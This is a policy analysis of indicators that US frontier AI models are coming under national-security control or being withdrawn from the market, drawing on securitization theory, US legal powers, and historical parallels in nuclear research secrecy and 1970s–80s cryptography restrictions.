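# Signs that frontier AI is being brought under national-security control and taken off the commercial market: cases, base rates and forecasts

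## What securitization and withdrawal mean, and which signs to watch

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Private companies build them and sell access to businesses and the public, mostly over the internet. Customers send questions and receive answers, but the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the company's machines. Governments are interested in these models because a system that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. That interest could lead a government to take power over who builds, studies, uses or sells the models. It could also lead to the strongest models leaving the market, so that ordinary customers could not buy access at any price.

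Securitization and withdrawal are no longer hypothetical. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. To judge whether this was a freak event or the first of many, a forecaster needs clearly distinct terms and signs that someone without inside knowledge can check.

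### Securitization

Securitization means treating a matter as a security threat that justifies exceptional state measures. The term comes from international relations and is unrelated to securitization in finance, which means bundling loans and selling them to investors. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains their definition, someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that a thing threatens the survival of something worth protecting, such as the state or the economy. If an audience accepts the claim, emergency measures that the ordinary rules would have forbidden become legitimate. A declaration that the audience does not accept is only a "securitizing move".

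On this account, people turn an issue into a security issue by speaking about it as one, and the size of the danger does not settle which issues they treat this way. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet terrorism brought mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. A forecaster should therefore treat evidence of how dangerous a model is as only indirect evidence of how hard a state will react to it.

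The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* finds the 1998 criteria for audience acceptance vague. It reports a proposal to treat policy change as the indicator of acceptance, but adds that policy changes by degrees, so there is no obvious point from which to measure. There is also seldom a single audience. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was what he needed. For AI in the United States, the audience that matters may be even smaller. An executive order or a letter from the Commerce Department needs no vote, so a few officials can be enough, provided the company complies and the courts do not intervene.

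*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, applies the theory to commercial models. It predicts that people will accept claims of a threat most readily when they have no direct experience that contradicts them, and that such claims will meet resistance where research is published and the software is open. If that is right, withholding a model makes securitization easier, because fewer people can try the model and dispute what officials say about it.

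Public statements about AI in 2026 fit the pattern, except that the first alarm came from the seller. Early in the year Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, an ability that hackers could exploit. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's technology council, as saying that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though this is Sacks's own hostile paraphrase. It is unusual for the seller of a securitized good to raise the first alarm, and this makes official alarm harder to interpret.

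Describing AI as a security threat also does not determine what rules will follow. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, argues that securitization theory is good at explaining why AI reached the security agenda but poor at explaining how each system of government turns the threat into rules. Understanding that requires looking at the measures themselves.

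### Two outcomes that can come apart

From here on, state control means a government's power to decide who may build, study, use or sell a model, whether or not it owns the company. Withdrawal means removing a company's most capable model from general sale, or deciding never to put it on sale.

Securitization and withdrawal can each happen without the other. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which went on selling chips as before. A similar stake in an AI company would give officials a say in its affairs while its products stayed on the market. It might even make withdrawal less likely, since the government would gain from sales as a shareholder. By contrast, in February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for some months because it was concerned about misuse, not because a government had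 ordered it to.

The June 2026 export order produced both securitization and withdrawal, which is one reason people confuse them. That confusion leads to predictable forecasting errors. A forecaster who expects "nationalization" may wrongly count a government shareholding as half the way to ending public access. Someone who watches only for government orders will miss a company that keeps its best model in-house because it decides the model is worth more, or is safer, there.

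Securitization and withdrawal are both matters of degree. Vetted access falls between open sale and no sale, with a model offered only to customers whom the company or the state has checked and approved. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, cannot be withdrawn after release. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public. For these models, withdrawal can only mean leaving the next one unpublished.

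### The signs

The table lists eight signs, roughly from weakest to strongest. A sign bears on an outcome if seeing it should change one's estimate of how likely that outcome is.

| Sign | What an outsider could observe | Outcome it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in official speech | Speeches, hearings and orders that call a model a weapon or a threat to the country | State control, weakly |
| Security clearances for staff | Job advertisements that ask for a clearance; statements by companies or officials. Individual clearances are not public | State control |
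| Vetted access | An application form in place of a price; a list of partners | Withdrawal; also state control if officials approve the customers |
| Review before release | The order that sets it up; a gap between announcement and sale. Test results and thresholds may be secret | State control; withdrawal if reviews end in refusals |
| Equity stakes | Press releases, securities filings, budget documents | State control |
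| Export orders | A letter that the company or the press publishes; a sudden outage; court filings | Both |
| Classified weights | Little directly: a model disappears from the catalogue, its researchers stop publishing, posts on the project require clearances | Both |
| A ban on sale | A statute, rule or order with a date; the product leaves the price list | Both |

Several of these signs have innocent explanations. A security clearance is a government decision, made after a background check, that a person may see classified information. A laboratory may want its staff cleared simply to keep spies out. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, lists access to the government's personnel vetting among the forms of voluntary help that officials could offer AI developers. A rise in cleared staff may therefore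 mean that a company is working more closely with the government but still decides what it sells.

Vetted access is evidence of withdrawal alone if the company picks its own partners. If the government decides who gets access, it is also evidence of securitization. For example, O'Brien reported that when OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, only customers approved by the Trump administration could use it.

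Review before release is the sign that outsiders can see only in outline. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The order applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the scheme as voluntary and short of licensing. Yet the title of Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) already refers to a "de facto" licensing system, and in mid-October Conner noted that the administration had still not released the framework. Because the threshold is secret and the framework unpublished, outsiders cannot count how many models went through review, or how many came out late or changed. They can see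 only the date a company announces a model and the date the public can buy it.

Classified weights would be the strongest sign in the table short of an outright ban, and the hardest to detect. Only people with clearance may see classified information, and they may handle it only on approved systems, so a company could not keep selling a model to the public once the government had classified its weights. Secrecy would also hide the decision, so observers would have to infer it from absences, such as a missing release. Those can have many other causes, including a failed training run or a commercial choice.

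### Legal powers and their reach

The law partly determines which signs can appear. The United States has no statute written to take an AI model off the market, so officials who want to act use laws written for other purposes. Each of these laws covers only part of a private AI company's business.

| Power | What it reaches | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Classification under Executive Order 13526 | Information that the government owns, produces, has others produce for it, or controls | A model that a company makes with its own money and keeps on its own machines |
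| Atomic Energy Act | Restricted Data: nuclear information that the law treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it | AI research in general |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions described in patent applications, including private ones; a secrecy order forbids the inventor to disclose them | Anything a company keeps as a trade secret and never files |
| Export controls | Goods, software and technical knowledge that pass to foreigners, including foreigners inside the country | Sales to Americans, at least on paper |
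| Defense Production Act | A company's order book: the President can require it to accept federal contracts and fill them first | No plain power to forbid other sales |
| Procurement rules | Companies that want federal business | Companies that can do without it |

Export controls aimed at foreigners can also cut off domestic customers. The June 2026 order required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, inside or outside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled the models for everyone. The order's legal basis is arguable, because someone who queries a model on the company's servers never receives its weights. But it took effect the day it arrived, before any court could review it.

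The Defense Production Act, by contrast, serves to get the state more of something. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes Title I of this 1950 law as a power to make businesses accept and prioritize federal contracts, and Title III as financial incentives to expand production. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Whether he could depends on what the government demands, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). An order under the act would count as state control but would have no direct effect on public sales, except that a company short of computing power might have to serve its other customers last. The act needs regular renewal. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that most of its powers would expire on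 September 30, 2026, and that a bill before Congress would extend them by five years.

Procurement rules have the narrowest formal reach. Mitch and colleagues note that security conditions in federal contracts bind only developers who choose to do business with the government, and that overly strict conditions may drive developers away. The pressure on a company depends on how much it needs the government's business.

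Classification, the power most people have in mind when they imagine a secret AI model, fits privately made weights badly. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions, all required. An authorized official must make the decision, the official must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure threatens, and the information must fall in a listed category. A frontier model could meet these three, since the categories include scientific and technological matters that relate to national security. The fourth condition, that the information be "owned by, produced by or for", or under the control of, the US government, is the obstacle, because the weights of a commercial model belong to the company that trained it. The order is still current, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) relies on it for guidance on how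 agencies may use AI with classified information.

There are ways around the ownership test. If an agency pays for a model, or for a special version of one, what it pays for is information produced for the government. A contractor or licensee who develops something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The phrase "under the control" is the most open to interpretation. A minority shareholding would probably not satisfy it, but a contract that let an agency dictate who may use a model might. Contracts and special government versions therefore deserve more attention than speeches, because they can make a private model subject to classification when it otherwise would not be.

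The same order bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A company's lawyers would cite both prohibitions, but neither would stop a determined official with a plausible security reason, because the first depends on the official's purpose and the second on a judgment about whether the research is relevant to national security.

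The classification order is also hard to apply to model weights because it is written for documents. Each document needs a classification level, a declassification date and markings that show which portions are secret, but weights have no paragraphs to mark. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) finds a similar mismatch in the rules for intelligence agencies under Executive Order 12333. Those rules assume records that an analyst can tag, retrieve and delete, whereas a model learns patterns from its training data and stores no such records. The closest fit in the classification order is its clause on compilations, under which individually harmless items may be classified together if the combination reveals something new. A model that is trained on public text and can find unknown software flaws somewhat resembles such a compilation, but a compilation must also meet the ownership test.

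Congress could remove the difficulty by passing a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which ownership does not matter. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat model weights differently from research under such a law. They argue that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, which are instructions to a machine, but probably does protect algorithms and research papers, which people write for other people. A law that made AI research secret would therefore be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. If they are right, the Constitution is a smaller obstacle to restricting a finished model than to restricting the knowledge of how to make one. They also conclude that either kind of restriction would need new legislation, so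 outsiders can watch for bills in Congress, which are public.

### Turning signs into probabilities

Forecasters use three terms that a simple example can explain. Suppose someone asks whether a certain bookshop will close within the year, and 10 out of 100 similar shops closed last year (the numbers are invented). The base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases or years. Here it is 10%, so the starting probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

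A passer-by then notices that the shelves are half empty. This is true of 60% of shops that are about to close and 15% of shops that will stay open, where the cause is late deliveries or bad management. The sign is therefore four times as likely in a shop that is about to close, and this figure, 60 divided by 15, is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 9 by four gives 4 to 9, or a probability of closure of about 31%, so the shop will probably survive even though the sign is strong.

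Resolution criteria are the written test that decides whether a forecast came true, for instance "no sales to the public for 60 days in a row, starting before December 31". Under that test, the 18-day halt in sales in June 2026 was not a withdrawal, but it would be under a test that counts any interruption of sales.

Several signs of state control can have the same cause, so it would be wrong to multiply their weights as if they were independent. An agency that works closely with a laboratory may give the laboratory's staff security clearances, review its models and approve its customers, all as parts of one arrangement. Those three signs together are then only slightly stronger evidence than one.

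The base rate is harder to get right than the likelihood ratio because the forecaster has to decide which cases are similar. A bookshop could be compared with all shops in the country, with other bookshops, or only with bookshops on the same street. For AI, the options differ more. Nuclear physics, civilian cryptography and private patents have all been subject to US national-security controls, but each would give a forecaster a very different base rate.

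## Nuclear research: from voluntary silence to state monopoly to licensed industry

Nuclear physics came under much tighter control than cryptography or private patents ever did. It went from open university research to a state monopoly in less than eight years, and it took another eighteen years for private firms to win the right to both run reactors and own their fuel. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. The table dates each step and lists what an outsider could have noticed.

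| Date | Step | Years since previous step | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus | – | The results, in scientific journals |
| February 1939 | Leo Szilard asks French physicists to consider holding back fission papers | 0.1 | Nothing; the letters were private |
| June 1940 | American journals let a committee of physicists screen fission papers | 1.3 | Fission papers disappear from the journals |
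| June 1942 | The US Army takes charge of the bomb project | 2.0 | Well-known physicists move to remote sites |
| August 1945 | The government publishes the Smyth Report after the bombing of Japan | 3.2 | The report itself |
| August 1946 | The Atomic Energy Act creates a state monopoly | 1.0 | The bill, the hearings and the debates |
| August 1954 | A new Act lets private firms run reactors under licence | 8.1 | The same |
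| August 1964 | Congress lets private firms own nuclear fuel | 10.0 | The same |

### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1940

Fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, those can split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs his response from private papers and interviews. On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the fission work in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject and that a telegram would follow if they agreed to stop.

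After weeks without a telegram, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Two groups at Columbia University in New York had found the same thing. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist there, disliked secrecy but gave way to his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

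Joliot-Curie refused within about a week. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact they believed two refugees had thought up. The French team expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and might lose the money it needed to develop it if others published first. The team also thought that copies would reach Germany anyway, and an American news service appeared to have already reported the main result, though it had confused two different experiments. On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

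Weart judges that the scheme came "within an inch of success", yet one refusal was enough to end it. Each laboratory would have lost by keeping quiet while another published. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit solved part of this problem by asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee. The committee would show sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates, so that authors would still get the credit. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission.

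The war had also changed people's minds. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the physicists at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The government had done almost nothing about secrecy. When Szilard raised it with the government's uranium committee on April 27, 1940, an admiral there suggested that the scientists censor themselves. A 1980 report by the House Government Operations Committee dates the physicists' agreement to that April, whereas Weart and Quist put general censorship in June. Szilard had already withheld one of his own papers in February.

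The silence probably hindered German reactor research. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. They kept their measurement secret. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. The American figure would have corrected their mistake, though no one can show that it would have given Germany a bomb.

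### The state takes over, 1940–1946

Government secrecy grew out of arrangements scientists had made. In the summer of 1940 President Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee, run by civilian scientists, to bring new science to the armed forces. Its leaders introduced strict compartmentalization, under which each person learned only what his task required. Quist finds that they did this largely to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. When the Army took over in June 1942, it tightened this system and extended it for the first time to many employees of private companies and universities.

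The Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed the silence early in 1942, when he searched American and British journals and found nothing on fission. Fermi, Szilard and other well-known physicists no longer appeared in them. As the House Government Operations Committee recounts, he concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on a uranium bomb. By October, a Soviet project had a leader.

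Flyorov's evidence was strong because many productive people had stopped publishing at the same time, on what had been the most exciting subject in physics. One person's silence could have meant illness or a change of interest, so the likelihood ratio was high only for the silence of the whole group. A forecaster who watches AI laboratories for missing papers needs to know, as well as Flyorov did, what the researchers would normally have published.

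Other signs of the project were easier to recognise in hindsight. A government minerals yearbook for 1943 mentioned a secret programme that had priority access to uranium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, said after the war that every American physicist had guessed what his laboratory was doing. But most Americans did not know of the project the day before the bombing of Hiroshima, although it had plants and laboratories in a dozen states.

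Within days of the bombings, the government published the Smyth Report, an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the project's organization and scientific principles but left out technical specifications, which stayed secret. The government chose what to release and still controlled the rest, so official openness does not by itself show that control is loosening.

In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. It favoured free circulation of basic science and restricted only related technical information. His committee found the two hard to separate, and in early 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States. By April the committee had retitled the bill's section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August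 1, 1946. It gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and control of the plants that made it.

The senators' report on the bill said the secrets offered temporary protection and described them as matters of science that "other nations can and will discover".

### From monopoly to licences, 1946–1964

The Commission released information slowly at first. In August 1948 it opened most research in physics and biology but kept work on uranium, plutonium and reactors secret. By 1953 companies that wanted to build power stations were pressing for more information. Oscar Ruebhausen, a lawyer speaking for a New York bar association committee, told Congress that the state had closed off an entire science and a new industry, and that it would not have done the same to electronics, chemistry or aircraft.

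Foreign progress helped the companies' case. In 1954 President Eisenhower told Congress that the 1946 Act rested on an American monopoly of atomic weapons that no longer existed. The Act of August 30, 1954 let private firms build and run reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. It also let the Commission declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk", whereas previously publication could not harm "the common defense and security" at all. From April 1955 firms could apply for permits to see secret data with civilian uses, and the Commission introduced a lower grade of security clearance for people who needed only less sensitive material. Private ownership of fuel followed in 1964.

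The definition of what was secret, however, hardly changed in 1954. As licensed companies began selling electricity from reactors and the commercial market grew, the state kept control of weapons data, bound the companies' staff to secrecy and decided who could operate a plant.

### How "born secret" works

Restricted Data is the category of information that the Act protects. Lawyers and officials describe it as "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase is in the statute. On the government's reading, the rule works like this:

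1. The statute defines the category by subject. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy.
2. Anyone who produces new information on these subjects has produced Restricted Data, unless the government has already declassified that area. No official has to see it or stamp it first.
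3. The information stays secret until the government decides to release it.
4. Until then, the person who thought of it may share it only with people who have a clearance and need to know it. Quist notes that someone could lawfully have an idea and then lack the clearance to keep a record of it.
5. If that person is about to disclose it, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. Under the law as it stood in 1979, disclosing it with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States, or to help a foreign country, carried up to ten years in prison.

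Ordinary classification under an executive order runs the other way, since nothing is secret until an official decides that it is.

Whether the first step covers private work with no link to the government has never been settled. Alex Wellerstein writes in his history *Restricted Data* (2021), quoted in a Physics World review, that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret whoever produces it. The Attorney General took that view in 1947, but he also suggested that Congress remove the doubt by adding the words "whatever the source or origin", which Congress never did.

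The question of whether the Act covered privately generated data hardly arose in the 1950s, because the companies that handled secret nuclear data had accepted the Commission's rules by contract. In the 1960s the Commission's staff drafted a regulation for private data, but a Justice Department lawyer replied in 1965 that his department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act reached such data. The staff revised the draft repeatedly, and in 1969 the commissioners postponed it for the last time. The Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's powers, did not issue a rule until 1998. According to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, the department was responding to critics who opposed classifying private information at all. Under the rule, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally make any decision to classify private information, put it in writing,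 and announce it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, which gives observers a public sign to watch for.

One exception is closer to what is now proposed for AI. Research on new ways of separating uranium isotopes becomes secret only when it shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. The 2026 label "covered frontier model" likewise depends on what a model turns out to be able to do.

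### Four tests on private work

The rule's practical force shows best in cases where private people did the work.

**Gas centrifuges.** Natural uranium is mostly an isotope that cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter isotope, uranium-235, which can. When American companies took an interest in 1960, the Commission feared that the method would let other countries build small, hidden plants. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) made public a Union Carbide report from that period, which concluded that a small clandestine plant would not be too difficult to build. From April 1961, companies needed a permit for centrifuge research, even if they did not use the Commission's data. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked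 four permit holders to stop, and they did. Outsiders could read the permit rule when it came out, but the study that best explained the Commission's alarm was released only about half a century later.

**KMS Fusion.** In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner was working with KMS Industries, a Michigan company, to compress pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers until they fused. The idea overlapped with the design of hydrogen bombs, which Brueckner knew from earlier work at Los Alamos, and the Atomic Energy Commission told him to stop. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he recalled that the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, then let the company proceed, that the delay had lasted only a few months, and that officials had been strict but fair. Wellerstein remarks that letters from the time give a less friendly impression. The Commission attached secrecy rules to its permission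 through a "no-fund" contract, under which the government paid nothing but the company accepted its controls.

The state was also a competitor. Mehlhorn (2024) recounts in *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy* that the government's Livermore laboratory had a classified laser fusion programme by 1963, which investors in KMS could not have known about when the company began. KMS raised private money, announced in 1974 that it had produced fusion neutrons, and promised electricity for the grid within ten years. Its results fell far short of its simulations. Brueckner later said the estimate of the laser energy required was off by a factor of a thousand, so technical problems damaged the company more than secrecy did.

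SILEX, a process that originated in Australia, uses lasers to enrich uranium. On June 26, 2001, the Energy Secretary declared some privately generated information about it to be Restricted Data. This was the first use of the 1998 rule, and the required notice made the declaration public the same day. Secrecy News later called the case unique, then published a correction. It quoted the Energy Department's director of classification, who remembered at least one other case, and a former director, who remembered that officials had treated some KMS technology as classified. The correction also cited a 1972 notice instructing anyone who demonstrated a new separation process to report it. If specialists can miss cases like these, a count from public records is a minimum.

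**United States v. Progressive.** In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, finished an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He doubted the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because those documents were mainly historical, and the government stressed that this time a statute supported its case. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, with substantially the same information, and the government dropped the case the next day, before any appeal court had ruled on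 the injunction.

The *Progressive* case is a poor test of whether the state can own a new private idea, because the government already had the information and had classified it. It is better evidence about enforcement. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, raises the question of whether officials leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. A lawsuit confirms that the material is worth suppressing. The suit was public, but many filings stayed sealed until a settlement in September 1980 released about 95% of the secret material.

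Across the four cases, the government prevailed over companies that depended on its permits or cooperation, but failed against a magazine that needed neither. That dependence mattered more than the wording of the Act. In 1950, *Scientific American* had cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies, but it complied voluntarily and no court tested the request. Private work stopped outright only in the centrifuge case, where officials feared that a cheaper method would make their other controls useless.

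### How far the comparison with AI holds

The main objection to comparing AI with nuclear research is that nuclear control relied on a scarce material and began before there were customers. A bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, testified that obtaining these was harder than building the weapon. Whoever owned the material could decide who made a bomb. When Congress created the monopoly in 1946, no household or business was buying nuclear power, so the Act took nothing off the market. A similar law for AI would cut off paying customers, who could complain to Congress and go to court.

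Nuclear research and frontier AI also differ in where the knowledge originated. Quist points out that for years nearly all American atomic information came from government projects, so a rule that made it secret from the start mostly confirmed existing practice. Most other military technology came from private companies, and the government had to act to classify it. Frontier AI is closer to this second case. It also lacks the wartime setting. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's former deputy, recalled telling the Air Force Secretary in 1950 that a project with such secrecy was possible "only" in wartime.

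A good reply is that computing power is scarce too. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialized chips, in buildings that are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Only a few companies can pay for this. A government could license large computing sites as the Commission licensed reactors, or write to the few firms that own them. The export order of June 2026 needed no inspectors and no control over the wider science. On this view, a chokepoint makes control possible, and computing power can serve about as well as uranium.

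The reply is persuasive about state control as long as the chokepoint lasts. Model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied, and an inspector at the computing site can do nothing about a copy that has already left. Better training methods could also let smaller sites produce equally capable models. Nuclear officials had this worry about centrifuges, and their response only partly succeeded. The United States reached an understanding on secrecy with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands in 1960, but Burr notes in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that it did not prevent A. Q. Khan from stealing the technology, which then spread to Iran and North Korea.

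The nuclear case adds one example to the base rate of fields coming under full state control. That took about seven and a half years from the discovery that made the field dangerous, with a world war in between. The case doesn't show a government taking an established product off the market, because no such product existed yet. Once companies wanted to sell nuclear power, commercial demand pushed the state from monopoly towards licensing. AI companies already have that demand, so state control of AI is more likely to take the form of licensing than of a monopoly like the one in 1946.

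## Cryptography: US attempts to restrict civilian research and products, 1975 to 2000

Cryptography is the making and breaking of codes. Until the 1970s, most of the Americans who understood it well worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Then academics developed strong codes without the agency's help, and businesses began to need them. Over the next 25 years the government tried to restrict first the research and then the products. By 1981 it had settled for voluntary cooperation on research, but it continued to restrict products until January 2000.

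### Papers and patents, 1976–1982

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency "regarded the technique as classified", even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. Nuclear law might have supported classifying work done without secret material, but no comparable statute covered cryptography.

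The first threat was a letter that J. A. Meyer sent from a private address in July 1977. He warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, that articles on encryption might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These regulations require a licence to export weapons and technical data about them, and the weapons listed included cipher equipment. On Meyer's reading, a talk or a journal that reached foreigners was an export. Journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied any part in the letter. A Senate committee also found that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982).

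Hellman was due to speak at a symposium at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told him that if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman presented his two students' papers himself while they stood beside him on the stage, and the government did nothing. He had chosen to present them because a tenured professor could survive a long court case more easily than a student.

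In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the President's science adviser that the arms regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The government did not release this advice, so researchers worried about the regulations for almost two years before a House subcommittee published the opinion in February 1980.

The NSA had stronger legal authority under patent law, which allows secrecy orders without court approval and punishes violations with up to two years in prison. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee campus. An order dated April 21, 1978, with no stated reason or end date, forbade him to discuss the device with anyone except federal agents. Anyone who had asked the department secretary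 for Davida's technical report may already have received a copy, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it.

The university's chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the order was lifted by mid-June, after eight weeks. Writing on the applicant's behalf, Bremer (1978) said in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* that the applicant had not used the formal appeal procedure and that the university's contacts had apparently got the order lifted.

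Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors received their order the same spring, covering a cheap voice scrambler they had designed for radio and telephone. A reader's comment under Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes the NSA's account of the decision. The agency's research and communications-security staff opposed the order, and one senior official argued that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The staff who intercepted foreign signals wanted it, and the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai went to the press, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978. Inman later complained that the affair had been good advertising for the scrambler.

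It seems unlikely that, beyond the two publicized cases, other inventors had received secrecy orders and kept quiet about them. Inman testified in March 1980 that the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six on inventions from the 1930s and the seventh from 1967. He had also begun requiring a board of senior staff to approve any new request by the agency.

Inman wanted more power than this and floated a law for cryptography modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's hold generally. Inman then turned to persuasion, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered and rejected compulsory review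 of papers, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

The scheme that the group recommended in 1981 worked as follows:

1. The NSA invited authors to send it a manuscript at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
2. The agency returned the manuscript promptly and explained, as far as secrecy allowed, any change, cut or delay it wanted.
3. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
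4. The author could still publish, whatever the answer.

Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, but it did not. Wallerstein reports that about 46 papers had gone through the system by 1982, that the NSA saw a security problem in two, and that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, puts the number at 25 by the same year. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so on either count a good share of authors took part.

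Accounts also differ on how long the scheme lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no lasting chilling effect on research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both may be right, since authors could stop using a voluntary scheme without anyone abolishing it. The NSA was never satisfied with the scheme and worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal's referees before NSA staff had read it.

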